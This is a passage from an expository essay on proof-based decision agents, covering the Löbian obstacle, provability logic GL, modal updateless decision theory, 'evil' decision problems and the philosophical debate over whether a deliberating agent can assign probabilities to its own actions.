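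If "my system" also includes the assumption of consistency itself, the agent searches a system that has its own consistency as an axiom, and such a system is inconsistent. One could instead assume the consistency of an idealised version of the agent with unlimited computing power, but a system's consistency depends on its axioms and rules, not on how long anyone searches. A prover with limited resources may never find a contradiction in its system even if one exists.

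### Soundness as a norm

Some critics of the Löbian obstacle deny that an agent needs a proof of soundness. Soundness links formulas to the things they describe, and on this view a formal system can't establish that link from within. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason correctly from its own rules and still be wrong about the game. The agent should therefore treat the truth of its theorems as a norm held outside the system, test the theorems against the world, and revise its reasoning when they don't match. It can extend the same trust to a successor that acts only on proofs in S.

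It is hard to say what the agent would do differently under this norm. If the norm is added to the proof search as the axiom "S is sound", the agent has a stronger system that still cannot prove its own soundness. If the axiom also asserts the soundness of the system that includes it, that system is inconsistent. If the norm is never added to the agent's program, the program and the theorems about it stay the same.

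Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from accepting a proof it can inspect, since the proof itself establishes the conclusion. The obstacle is trusting the successor's future proofs, which the agent has not seen. A defender can reply that the agent and its successor need only agree to accept proofs in S, whatever else they believe, but this doesn't explain why the agent should trust proofs it hasn't seen.

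Slepnev's agent behaves much as this view recommends. It acts on the theorems of S without a proof that S is sound, and it does well if S is in fact good enough. An agent that searches for proofs in PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" follows the same norm and takes b.

The empirical part of the proposal is more useful. If the chicken rule fires, S has proved something false about the agent's action, and a designer who sees this can replace S before the next decision. A payoff that differs from the proved one also shows that S has proved something false. But both tests work only after the agent has acted, and neither would detect the loss of the 1,000 in the swapped world above, because the agent gets exactly the payoff it proved it would get.

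### Logics of belief without Löb's theorem

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) keeps self-reference and gives up a standard axiom of belief. It uses modal logics in which Bφ means the agent believes φ and Kφ means the agent knows φ. Löb's theorem holds for belief if the language contains self-referential sentences and the logic has counterparts of the three derivability conditions. The counterpart of Iteration is positive introspection, Bφ → BBφ, which means that if the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ.

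The usual logic of belief, KD45, satisfies these conditions and has ¬B⊥ as a theorem, so the agent believes no contradiction. Since ¬B⊥ is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥, Necessitation gives B(B⊥ → ⊥), and Löb's theorem gives B⊥, which contradicts ¬B⊥. The usual logics of knowledge add the truth axiom Kφ → φ, because nobody can know a falsehood. With Löb's theorem, this axiom implies that the agent knows every sentence. Ahrenbach calls such a failure a "crash".

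His two logics drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. In the stronger one, an agent that believes φ doesn't believe that it fails to know φ; in the weaker one, such an agent doesn't know that it fails to know φ. He rejects the more demanding axiom Bφ → BKφ as overconfident. Since knowledge implies belief in his logics, that axiom would also bring back positive introspection and, with it, Löb's theorem.

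A proof-based agent cannot simply make the same change, because Iteration is a theorem for provability in PA or ZFC. The derivation above about the second action depends on Iteration. Ahrenbach's logics therefore describe agents whose beliefs differ from the theorems of such a system. He leaves open whether agents built on these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

His repair also fails for knowledge if the language is as expressive as he wants. Let D be a sentence equivalent to ¬KD, informally "the agent does not know this sentence". If KD holds, the truth axiom gives D, and D gives ¬KD. So ¬KD is a theorem, and so is D. Necessitation then gives KD, which contradicts ¬KD. Philosophers call this argument the paradox of the knower, and it does not use positive introspection.

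The paradox doesn't affect Ahrenbach's belief operator, which has no axiom Bφ → φ. To avoid it for knowledge, one would have to give up the truth axiom or Necessitation, or restrict self-reference. Ahrenbach considers dropping the truth axiom and keeping Löb's theorem, as provability logic does, but he thinks a notion of knowledge without truth would need a philosophical defence that he isn't prepared to give.

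## Computing the agent's action in provability logic

So far, we have needed a separate argument about what S proves for each variant of the proof-based agent. If the agent has a halting oracle and finite lists of actions and payoffs, we can usually find its action more quickly by writing the agent and its world as formulas of a modal logic and doing a short mechanical calculation. The same calculation shows what the agent would do if S were inconsistent or nearly so.

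### The logic GL

Provability logic is usually called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas combine propositional variables such as p with ⊥, the ordinary connectives and □. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies, Distribution and Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which formalises Löb's theorem. Its rules are modus ponens and Necessitation. GL can derive Iteration, □φ → □□φ, so it doesn't need it as an axiom. To see this, let χ be "φ and □φ". Then φ implies □χ → χ, so □φ implies □(□χ → χ). By Löb's axiom, □φ therefore implies □χ, which implies □□φ. The formula □φ → φ is not an axiom because, by Löb's theorem, adding it for every φ would make GL inconsistent.

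GL captures everything that PA can prove about its own provability in this restricted language. *A primer on provability logic* states that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence we get by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. We can therefore establish a theorem of GL by reasoning about PA, without memorising GL's axioms. GL cannot express the length of a proof, so it suits agents with an oracle better than agents with a limited search.

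### Self-reference without the diagonal lemma

An agent's action depends on what S proves about that action, so the formula for the action refers to itself. The diagonal lemma shows that such sentences exist, but not whether they are true. We can often determine that using GL. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* credits the key result, the fixed-point theorem, to Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin, who proved it independently in 1975.

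Suppose that every occurrence of p in a formula F(p) lies inside a □. By the fixed point theorem for GL, there is a formula B without p such that GL ⊢ B ↔ F(B), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. An algorithm can compute B from F.

For example, Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, and the solution is ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to Con(S). Henkin's sentence satisfies p ↔ □p, and the solution is ⊤, which is trivially true. Without the condition on p, an equation may have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or every sentence may solve it, as with p ↔ p.

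The theorem also covers several formulas that refer to one another, and its uniqueness part applies to sentences of arithmetic as well as to modal formulas. The extension to arithmetic makes GL useful here. The statement "A()=1" is an enormous sentence when written out in arithmetic, because it describes the run of a program with an oracle. If S proves that this sentence satisfies a suitable modal equation, it is equivalent to the equation's short solution.

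*From halting oracles to modal logic* gives an example in which the utility is 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 if S proves "A()=1 implies U()=10", and action 2 otherwise. Let a stand for A()=1 and u for U()=10. From the world and agent programs, S proves u ↔ a and a ↔ □(a → u). Substituting a for u gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since a → a is a tautology, this reduces to a ↔ ⊤, so the agent takes action 1.

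*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) begins with the same equation, a ↔ □(a → u), and varies the definition of u. If u is simply true, or equivalent to a, the solution is ⊤. If u is simply false, or equivalent to ¬a, the solution is □⊥, which is false as long as S is consistent. Except when u is simply false, a takes the truth value that makes u true. Slepnev calls the relation between a and u "logical causality" in this sense. The truth of u depends on a in a way that the agent can use, even though one sentence of arithmetic does not cause another.

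### Evaluation by levels

For a formula without variables, we can calculate truth values at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on instead of doing the algebra. At each level, the connectives work as usual, ⊥ is false, and □φ is true exactly when φ is true at every lower level.

There is no level below 0, so every □φ holds at level 0, including □⊥. Level 0 therefore behaves as if S were inconsistent and proved everything. At level 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at level 0, but □□⊥ is true. Level 1 therefore behaves as if S were consistent but proved its own inconsistency, or equivalently, as if S were consistent but S+Con(S) were not. In general, □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, holds at the levels below n and fails from level n on.

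The rule also solves self-referential equations. In Gödel's equation p ↔ ¬□p, □p is true at level 0, so p is false there. At level 1, □p is false because p is false at level 0, so p is true, and it stays true at every higher level. The formula ¬□⊥ is also false at level 0 and true at every higher level. Each value of p depends only on values at lower levels, so the calculation is not circular and gives exactly one value at each level. It would be circular if p appeared outside the box, as in p ↔ ¬p, because we would need the value of p at a level to calculate that same value.

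These levels are the ranks of worlds in the possible-worlds models of GL. There, □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every world accessible from it. Accessibility is transitive, and no chain of accessible worlds goes on forever. *Provability logic*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia Arbital, defines the rank of a world as the length of the longest chain that starts from it. A world of rank n has access to worlds of every lower rank and to no others, so the truth of a formula without variables depends only on the rank.

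A calculation by levels always ends. A boxed formula □φ can change its value only once, from true to false, because once φ is false at one level, □φ is false at all later levels. An agent's formula contains finitely many boxes, and once two successive levels agree on all of them, no value changes at later levels.

Suppose S is Σ1-sound. Then the value a formula settles on is its true value. If φ holds from level N on, then ¬□ᴺ⊥ → φ holds at every level, so it is a theorem of GL and therefore true. Since S is Σ1-sound, ¬□ᴺ⊥ is also true, and φ follows. S also proves φ exactly when φ holds at every level, which gives a quick test of whether the agent's action is provable.

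### Four agents in the five-and-ten problem

Action 1 is again taking the five dollars, and action 2 is taking the ten. At each level, the oracle answers "yes" to a question if the sentence asked about holds at all lower levels. We run the agent's program with these answers, note the action and the payoff, and go on to the next level.

The first agent is Benson-Tilsen's, with a list of payoffs that begins with 5 for action 1 and with 0 for action 2. The next two follow the chicken rule and differ only in which action they check first. The fourth is the descending search, which tests a payoff of 10 before 5 and action 1 before action 2.

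| Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, tests 0 first for action 2 | All answers are yes. Keeps 5 and 0. Takes 5 | "A()=2 implies U()=0" held at level 0, where the agent took 5. Keeps 5 and 0. Takes 5 | As at level 1. Takes 5 |
| Chicken rule, checks five first | "A()≠1": yes. Takes 5 | "A()≠1": no, false at level 0. "A()≠2": yes. Takes 10 | Both answers are no. Compares 5 with 10. Takes 10 |
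| Chicken rule, checks ten first | "A()≠2": yes. Takes 10 | "A()≠2": no, false at level 0. "A()≠1": yes. Takes 5 | Both answers are no. Compares 5 with 10. Takes 10 |
| Descending search, tries five first | "A()=1 implies U()=10": yes. Takes 5 | The same question: no, false at level 0. "A()=2 implies U()=10": yes. Takes 10 | As at level 1. Takes 10 |

The naive agent takes the five dollars at every level, so S proves A()=1, as Benson-Tilsen's nine-line derivation from Löb's theorem showed. If S is sound, it does not prove which action any of the other three agents takes, because each acts differently at different levels.

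The rows also show what each agent needs from S. The second and fourth agents need only that S is consistent, and they take the ten dollars from level 1 on. The third also needs S+Con(S) to be consistent. The level 1 column gives the true values if S is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". The descending search would have the same row as the chicken rule with the same order of actions if an unattainable payoff of 1,000 were at the top of its list. A later section uses the table to consider what probability a reasoner should give to each action.

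### Modal updateless decision theory

Fallenstein's version of modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT) is the descending search written in the provability logic GL. Actions and outcomes are numbered, where outcome 1 is the best and action 1 is the default.

With two actions and two outcomes, let a stand for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the better outcome occurs". The whole agent is then one formula:

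a ↔ □(a → u) ∨ (¬□(¬a → u) ∧ (□(a → ¬u) ∨ ¬□(¬a → ¬u)))

The agent takes action 1 if that provably gives the better outcome. If neither action provably gives the better outcome, the agent still takes action 1 when action 1 provably gives the worse outcome or when S proves nothing about action 2. Slepnev's original modal agent collects all the provable implications and picks the one with the best outcome. With the same tie-breaking and the same default, the two agents make the same choices. The formulas get longer with more actions and outcomes, but a program can generate them by going through every possible pattern of answers from the oracle.

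A general definition has to treat the agent and the world differently. In a modal decision theory, the variables for outcomes occur only inside boxes, because the agent cannot run the world that contains it and has to reason about that world instead. In a modal decision problem, the variables for the agent's actions may also occur outside boxes, because the world can run the agent. When we substitute the decision problem into the decision theory, every reference to the action is inside a box. By the fixed-point theorem, any modal decision theory therefore takes exactly one well-defined action in any modal decision problem.

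All of this is mechanical, so a computer can do it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) represent players as modal formulas, and two of them wrote a program that confirmed the results of matches between these players. Fallenstein and Soares later extended the program to modal UDT. For one variant of Newcomb's problem, its output contradicted their whiteboard proof, and when they rechecked the proof they found a mistake. Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, so it can be hard, but the formulas for typical agents are short.

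### When modal UDT gets the best outcome

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can do as well as any agent in a large class of decision problems, called "provably extensional", provided that it searches a strong enough system. A problem is extensional (Benson-Tilsen's term is "behavioural") if agents that take the same action get the same outcome, and provably extensional if GL proves this. Any problem whose formulas mention the agent's action only outside boxes is provably extensional. Examples include the five-and-ten problem and Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's program.

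In such a problem each action i leads to one particular outcome f(i). Let φ be the conjunction of all these facts, "action 1 leads to f(1), action 2 leads to f(2)" and so on. It is a true modal formula without variables, although PA may be unable to prove it. Let the agent search for proofs in PA+φ. GL can express this without a second box, because PA+φ proves a sentence ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ. The proof then has three steps:

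1. PA+φ proves "the agent takes action i, so outcome f(i) occurs" for every i. The formula φ states what a program that always takes action i would get, and provable extensionality carries this over to the agent.
2. The search therefore stops at the best of the outcomes f(i), if it has not stopped earlier.
3. Since PA is sound and φ is true, the agent really gets the outcome named in the implication on which it acts. This outcome is at least as good as the best f(i), and no agent can do better than that.

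If PA already proves φ, as it does in the five-and-ten problem, the agent needs no extra axiom.

Supplying φ amounts to telling the agent the outcome of each action, which makes the result look less impressive. At a reader's suggestion, Fallenstein proved a version that compares modal UDT with one rival decision theory at a time. In this version, the added axiom need only be true and strong enough to prove which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets. Modal UDT then does at least as well as the rival, because it can prove that taking the rival's action would lead to the rival's outcome. It either takes that action or has already found one with an outcome at least as good.

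Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then showed that the agent doesn't need a special axiom for each problem. Barasz and colleagues define a series of systems in which PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the added axiom that PA+n is consistent. The strongest axiom of PA+n is equivalent to ¬□ⁿ⊥, which rules out the levels below n. Since φ is true, it holds at every level from some N on, so PA+N and every later system prove it. Each provably extensional problem therefore has an N such that modal UDT gets the best outcome with PA+n for every n ≥ N. Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for a version with an explicit chicken rule.

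A small example shows what the consistency axioms add. Let action 1 pay 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and let action 2 pay 0 if PA is consistent and 10 otherwise. An agent that searches PA behaves as follows:

| Level | First question with the answer "yes" | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does action 1 imply 10? | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Does action 2 imply 10? | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Does action 1 imply 0? | 1 | 10 |
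| 3 and later | Does action 2 imply 0? | 2 | 0 |

The agent takes action 2 and gets a payoff of 0. PA can prove that if PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1 at its first question. So PA proves that if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent and the payoff is 0. PA proves no payoff for action 1, so the agent acts on the implication for action 2, the only one it has. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom, proves that action 1 yields 10 and takes it.

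### "Evil" decision problems

The result lets us choose the formal system after we have seen the problem. No modal decision theory does best in every problem. An unfair world can easily defeat an agent by penalizing its algorithm, but drnickbone, a LessWrong user, described problems that defeat a chosen decision theory while still rewarding every agent only for its action. Fallenstein turned this argument into a proof in GL.

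Let T be the decision theory we want to defeat. The "evil" problem for T pays 5 to any agent that takes the action T takes in this same problem, and 10 to any agent that takes a different one. This definition refers to itself, so we construct it using a fixed point. Let B be the action T takes in a world that always pays 5 but is described to T as paying 10 if the agent's action differs from B. T's reasoning about this world occurs inside boxes, so B exists and is unique. The evil problem then compares the actual agent's action with B. That action appears only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional.

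T takes action B and gets 5. A program that takes some other action regardless of the problem gets 10. This holds for every T, including modal UDT with PA+n for any n.

The evil problem for modal UDT with PA and two actions is small enough to calculate. The table shows the action and, in brackets, the payoff at each level for this agent and for modal UDT with PA+1 in the same problem.

| System searched | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and later |
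|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | 1 (5) | 2 (5) | 1 (5) | 1 (5) |
| PA+1 | 1 (5) | 1 (10) | 1 (5) | 2 (10) |

The agent that searches PA takes action 1 and gets 5. Adding one consistency axiom solves this problem, since an agent that searches the stronger system takes action 2 and gets 10. But this second agent has an evil problem of its own, which requires an even stronger system. Each problem in the class can be solved by adding some number n of consistency axioms, but no single n is sufficient for all of them.

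An agent could try to avoid fixing n in advance by moving to the next system each time it fails to find a proof. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* considers this "escalating" version of modal UDT. Its later searches can prove that the earlier ones failed, because they assume the consistency of the earlier systems. But in worlds that use a fixed system PA+n to predict the agent, a program that always takes the same action can outperform it.

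### What counts as a fair problem

Extensionality makes Slepnev's informal notion of a fair problem precise. It excludes worlds that depend on the agent's source code, and also worlds that depend on what S can prove about the agent's action. Suppose a world gives 10 if S proves that the agent takes action 1, and 0 otherwise. One agent always takes action 1. Another takes action 1 if S is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. If S is consistent, both take action 1, but S proves this only for the first, so the first gets 10 and the second gets 0. In GL, this is the difference between □p and p. Two formulas can have the same truth value even when only one of them is provable, and the optimality results do not apply to worlds that depend on that difference.

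The evil problems pass this test, yet they are plainly designed to defeat one particular agent. One commenter argued that they therefore show little about the quality of a decision theory. To pick the better action by reasoning, a rival has to work out what T does, so it has to compute for longer than T. The problem is then just a computation slightly too hard for T, and T would do equally well if it were given the rival's action. Fallenstein's comparison result supports this reading, since it shows that modal UDT does as well as its rival when given that information as an axiom. The program that always takes the other action gets the 10 without any reasoning, but only because that action happens to be the right one for this problem.

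Whether T has made a mistake also depends on what we compare it with. The optimality results compare T with other agents in the same problem, some of which do better. We could instead ask what T would have got by taking the other action. The world's calculation of T's action would presumably have changed too, so T would still have received 5. Fallenstein finds the evil problems less troubling by this second standard. It is also closer to the agent's own standard, because the agent looks for proofs about its own action rather than about a replacement for itself.

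## What probability the agent's action has

The program A() is deterministic, so it either takes the five dollars or it doesn't. The sentence A()=1 is true or false in the same way as a sentence about the millionth digit of π. A probability of 0.99 that the agent takes the ten dollars can only describe someone's uncertainty about a mathematical sentence, perhaps a predictor's, a designer's or the agent's own. The number depends on the axioms they accept and on their opinion of the sentences those axioms don't settle.

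### Probabilities for sentences that S leaves open

Suppose a reasoner is certain of the axioms of S. A complete theory extending S is a consistent set of sentences that contains every theorem of S and, for each sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. If S is consistent and contains PA, it has infinitely many such extensions. A coherent probability P spreads a total weight of 1 over these extensions, and P(φ) is the total weight of those that contain φ. A commenter explains this definition under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about Paul Christiano's proposal for a theory that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

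It follows that every theorem of S has probability 1 and every sentence that S refutes has probability 0. If S proves that φ implies χ, then χ is at least as probable as φ, so sentences that S proves equivalent have the same probability. Any single undecided sentence can have any probability from 0 to 1, because some complete theories contain it, others contain its negation, and S does not determine how to weight them.

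A coherent probability is an idealisation, like the halting oracle. No program can compute one, even approximately, because no program can separate the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes.

### The action probabilities of the four agents

We can derive the action probabilities ourselves from the table of four agents in the five-and-ten problem. Each of its three columns of actions corresponds to a statement about the consistency of S:

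- ¬Con(S) holds only at level 0. Call its probability p₀.
- "Con(S) and ¬Con(S+Con(S))" holds only at level 1. Call its probability p₁.
- Con(S+Con(S)) holds from level 2 on. Call its probability p₂.

S proves that exactly one of these statements is true, so the three probabilities add up to 1. If two modal sentences of this kind hold at the same levels, they are provably equivalent, so they have the same probability. The agent that has the chicken rule and checks the five dollars first takes the five dollars only at level 0. So S proves that A()=1 is equivalent to ¬Con(S), and P(A()=1) = p₀. We can find the other agents' probabilities in the same way.

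Suppose S is ZFC, and the reasoner assigns 1% to "ZFC is inconsistent" and 0.5% to "ZFC is consistent, but ZFC+Con(ZFC) is not". That leaves 98.5% for "ZFC+Con(ZFC) is consistent".

| Agent | Takes the five dollars exactly if | P(five) | P(ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, tests 0 first for action 2 | always | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken rule, checks five first | ¬Con(ZFC) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Chicken rule, checks ten first | Con(ZFC) and ¬Con(ZFC+Con(ZFC)) | 0.005 | 0.995 |
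| Descending search, tries five first | ¬Con(ZFC) | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The equations are theorems, but the 1% and the 0.5% are the reasoner's own subjective probabilities. If S is Σ1-sound, it refutes none of the three statements, so any three non-negative numbers that add up to 1 are coherent probabilities for them. A reasoner convinced that ZFC is inconsistent could coherently be certain that the second agent takes the five dollars.

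The third agent needs a stronger assumption than the second to be sure of getting the ten dollars, but it is less likely to take the five in this example. If ZFC is inconsistent, the rule applies at the agent's first check, and the agent takes the ten dollars by luck.

PA proves the equivalences in the table whichever system the agent searches, so they also hold for a reasoner whose axioms differ from the agent's. If the agent searches PA and the reasoner is certain of the theorems of ZFC, then p₀ and p₁ are both 0, because ZFC proves that PA and PA+Con(PA) are consistent. The reasoner is then certain that each of the three repaired agents takes the ten dollars.

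### What the 0.99 measures

The 1% probability that the agent takes the five dollars measures doubt about ZFC's consistency, since the agent's program does not choose at random. Two copies of the second agent would each take the five dollars if and only if ZFC is inconsistent, so the probability that both take it is 0.01 and the probability that they act differently is 0. If each copy instead took the five dollars at random, independently and with probability 0.01, the probability that both took it would be 0.0001.

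The word "probability" could also suggest the truth value of A()=1, its status in ZFC, or how often such agents take the five dollars. These readings give different answers:

| Reading of "how likely is the five?" | Naive agent | Chicken rule, checks five first |
|---|---|---|
| Is A()=1 true? | Yes | No, if ZFC is consistent |
| Does ZFC decide it? | ZFC proves it | ZFC neither proves nor refutes it, if ZFC is Σ1-sound |
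| What is the reasoner's credence? | 1 | 0.01 |
| How many of 100 copies take the five? | All | None, if ZFC is consistent |

The fact that ZFC does not decide the agent's action does not by itself support any particular probability for it. All agents that run the second program with ZFC take the same action, so the frequency of an action among them is either 0 or 1. An intermediate frequency requires agents that differ, for instance in the systems they search. A designer could ask how often agents built on newly proposed systems would go wrong, since logicians have sometimes trusted an inconsistent system, as Gottlob Frege did before Bertrand Russell found the contradiction. The answer might influence the designer's credence in ZFC.

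Strict coherence does not fit ordinary doubts about ZFC very well. If ZFC were inconsistent, writing out the contradiction would give a proof of this in PA, so anyone with coherent probabilities who was certain of PA's theorems would give the inconsistency probability 1. Such a reasoner can therefore give it 1% only if ZFC is consistent. A mathematician who gives it 1% probably means that somebody might one day find a contradiction. She doesn't know all the theorems of PA, so her probabilities aren't strictly coherent. The equations still apply to her, because once she has followed the short proof that the second agent takes the five dollars if and only if ZFC is inconsistent, she has no reason to give the two statements different probabilities.

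### Adding Sound(ZFC)

Once the reasoner accepts Sound(ZFC) as an axiom, p₀ and p₁ fall to 0, because Sound(ZFC) implies that ZFC+Con(ZFC) is consistent. The reasoner is then certain that each repaired agent searching ZFC takes the ten dollars, even though the agents have not changed.

With the new axiom, the reasoner can no longer use conditional probability to work out what would happen if the agent took the five dollars. The conditional probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together, divided by the probability of the action. Without the axiom, the probability that the second agent would get 5 if it took action 1 was 0.01/0.01, or 1, which is the natural answer. With the axiom, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

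Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which values an action by the outcomes expected given that action, has the same gap. *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) notes that the theory leaves the desirability of an event undefined if the event has probability 0. Rabinowicz considers letting an agent have conditional probabilities even given an action of probability 0, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* We could then stipulate that taking the five dollars yields 5. But the axioms wouldn't single out this answer, because ZFC+Sound(ZFC) refutes A()=1 and so proves that A()=1 implies any payoff.

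Even before the change, the natural answer came with odd beliefs about ZFC. Given that the second agent takes the five dollars, the reasoner is certain that ZFC is inconsistent. Given that the third agent does, the reasoner is certain that ZFC is consistent but falsely proves its own inconsistency. Both conditional probabilities give the right payoff in the five-and-ten problem, where the payoff depends only on the action. They could give quite different answers in a world where payoffs also depended on the consistency of ZFC.

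Suppose instead that the agent searches for proofs in the stronger theory S′ = ZFC+Sound(ZFC). If it checks the five dollars first, it takes them if and only if S′ is inconsistent, so a reasoner who is certain only of the theorems of S′ is again unsure what the agent will do.

A reasoner who is certain only of ZFC, and who assigns the same 1% and 0.5% as before, has to trust the stronger agent less than the original one. S′ proves that ZFC+Con(ZFC) is consistent. If ZFC+Con(ZFC) were inconsistent, S′ would also prove that by writing out the contradiction, so S′ would itself be inconsistent. S′ is therefore inconsistent in both the 1% case and the 0.5% case, and the reasoner has to assign a probability of at least 1.5% to the stronger agent taking the five dollars.

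### When the action depends on its own probability

None of the four programs refers to P, so the agent can be the reasoner without any circularity. A problem arises if the program uses the agent's probability for its own action. Suppose an agent takes the five dollars exactly if it assigns a probability below 30% to taking them. If it assigns 29% and knows this, it can infer that it will take the five dollars, so it should be certain that it will. If it assigns 30% or more and knows this, it should be certain that it won't.

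Christiano's proposal deals with such cases by limiting what the reasoner knows about its own probabilities. If P(φ) lies strictly between two numbers, the reasoner is certain that it does, but need not know the exact value. The reasoner can then assign a probability of 30% to taking the five dollars and be certain that this probability is within any given margin of 30%, but uncertain whether it is slightly above or below. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* reports a proof that coherent assignments of this kind exist, but the proof does not show how to compute one.

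A version of the chicken rule could use probabilities, telling the agent to take any action to which it gives probability 0. A commenter on the post observed that a complete theory in which the agent takes an action for this reason assigns probability 0 to itself. The original rule is similar, because in every complete theory in which the second agent takes the five dollars, ZFC proves that the agent does not take them.

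### Whether a deliberating agent may predict itself

Philosophers have disputed since the 1970s whether an agent can assign a probability to an action while deciding whether to take it. Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" for the view that it can't. He applies this only to the present choice, and allows that an agent can predict its own later choices as it would anyone else's. Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent assigns none of its options probability 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it assigns them no probabilities at all. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend the strong thesis.

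Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent has no use for probabilities of its own actions, because it chooses the action it likes best, however probable that action is. Rabinowicz replies that a useless probability need not be harmful, and that the agent may have had good evidence for it before deliberating. He sees no reason for the agent to discard it. He also suggests some uses. An agent can save effort by giving little thought to an unattractive option that it is unlikely to choose. In some problems, the probability also affects the choice. In "Death in Damascus", the more an agent inclines towards one action, the more likely it becomes that circumstances favour the other, so its inclination reverses and then reverses again.

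As Spohn describes, Slepnev's agent with the chicken rule takes the ten dollars whether it gives this action probability 0.99 or 0.5, because its program compares only proved payoffs. The agent could store either number without contradiction, so Spohn's point that such a probability is not useful for choosing does not show that an agent must do without one.

#### Bets on one's own action

The other main argument starts from the idea that the odds at which someone will bet measure their credence. Spohn argues that odds don't affect whether someone accepts a bet on their own action. Suppose that a person facing the five and the ten can pay $10 for a bet that returns $16 if they take the five dollars. They accept, because the bet and the five dollars leave them with $11, which is more than the $10 they would get by taking the ten. They refuse to pay $5 for a bet that returns $8 on the same condition,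 because that would leave them with only $8. Both bets have the same odds, but only the net gain matters to the decision, so no betting odds could measure a credence about the action.

Rabinowicz accepts that betting odds can't measure the credence here, but he thinks the problem lies in the method of measurement. Offering the bet gives the agent a new reason to act and so changes the probability that the bet was supposed to measure. He adds that a version of the argument would also rule out credences about one's future actions, since a bet offered today can give the agent a reason to act tomorrow.

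We can calculate this disturbance for a proof-based agent. Suppose the first bet is already in force when the second agent in the table chooses, so that U() returns 11 if it takes the five dollars and 0 if it takes the ten. At level 0 the agent still takes the five because of its first check, and at level 1 it still takes the ten because of its second. From level 2 on it compares payoffs and now takes the five. With the probabilities used above, P(A()=1) rises from 0.01 to 0.995. If an onlooker bets on the original agent and the bet is not part of U(), the probability stays at 0.01, and the onlooker can treat odds of 1 to 99 as fair. An onlooker's bets can therefore measure a deterministic agent's action probabilities, but the agent's own bets cannot, which supports Rabinowicz's diagnosis.

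Rabinowicz also describes a bet that might work from the agent's own point of view. The agent commits to a price and a stake with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell the bet, so the commitment gives it no extra motive to act either way. An agent that judges each choice by its worst expected result accepts the commitment only if the price divided by the stake equals its credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare.

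A defender of the strong thesis can reply that credences are dispositions to bet. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that the thesis holds if we define credences as Frank Ramsey did in the 1920s, by an agent's choices among gambles. They compare the gambles to a bank of switches that the agent can set as it likes. We can infer the agent's credences about the world from the pattern of settings. A further gamble on the position of one switch only adds a reward for setting that switch, so we can't infer anything from it about what the agent believes. But they add that Ramsey's model is easy to extend, for instance with a digital assistant in the agent's pocket that predicts its actions, and that the thesis then fails.

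#### Levi's argument from empty principles

Levi's own argument assumes that principles of choice should sometimes divide the options open to an agent into those it may rationally choose and those it may not. Suppose that an agent prefers action a to action b and has credences about them that fix its betting odds. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) argues that the agent should be willing to pay up to the full stake for a bet on a, since it can accept the bet and choose a. Its credence in a is therefore 1, and it is absolutely certain that it will choose a. But an agent cannot regard an action as open if its beliefs rule it out, so only a remains open and the principle of choice has nothing to exclude. Levi calls this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He does not claim that such an agent is incoherent, only that it has no choice to make.

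Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to accept the bet and choose *a* together without being willing to accept the bet alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, yet unwilling to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Levi answers that the agent has no such doubt while deliberating, because accepting the bet and choosing *a* together is one of its options.

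The chicken rule gives agents something close to what Levi requires, which is only that an agent's beliefs rule out none of its options. Levi thinks Rabinowicz's weak thesis is too strong, because an event can have probability 0 and still be possible. For example, a fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time. If the agent's beliefs are the theorems of S, the naive agent violates Levi's requirement, since S proves that it takes the five dollars. An agent with the chicken rule satisfies it as long as S is sound. A reasoner can coherently give Con(ZFC) probability 1 without a proof. The second agent's taking the five dollars then has probability 0, but it is not ruled out, because ZFC does not refute it.

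A proof-based agent can also be certain of its action and still choose it, if it keeps predicting separate from choosing. Suppose its choice procedure searches for proofs in ZFC, while a separate part of the program reasons in ZFC+Sound(ZFC) and proves that the agent takes the ten dollars. The choice procedure has no access to this proof, so it still compares 5 with 10 and takes the ten because it is more. Rabinowicz describes a modular mind of this kind, in which predictions are available to the part that forms beliefs but hidden from the part that chooses, as the most attractive reading of the thesis he opposes. Proof-based agents need this separation because, if the choice procedure also used the stronger system, that system could not prove what the agent does unless it was unsound.

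#### Certainty, freedom and time

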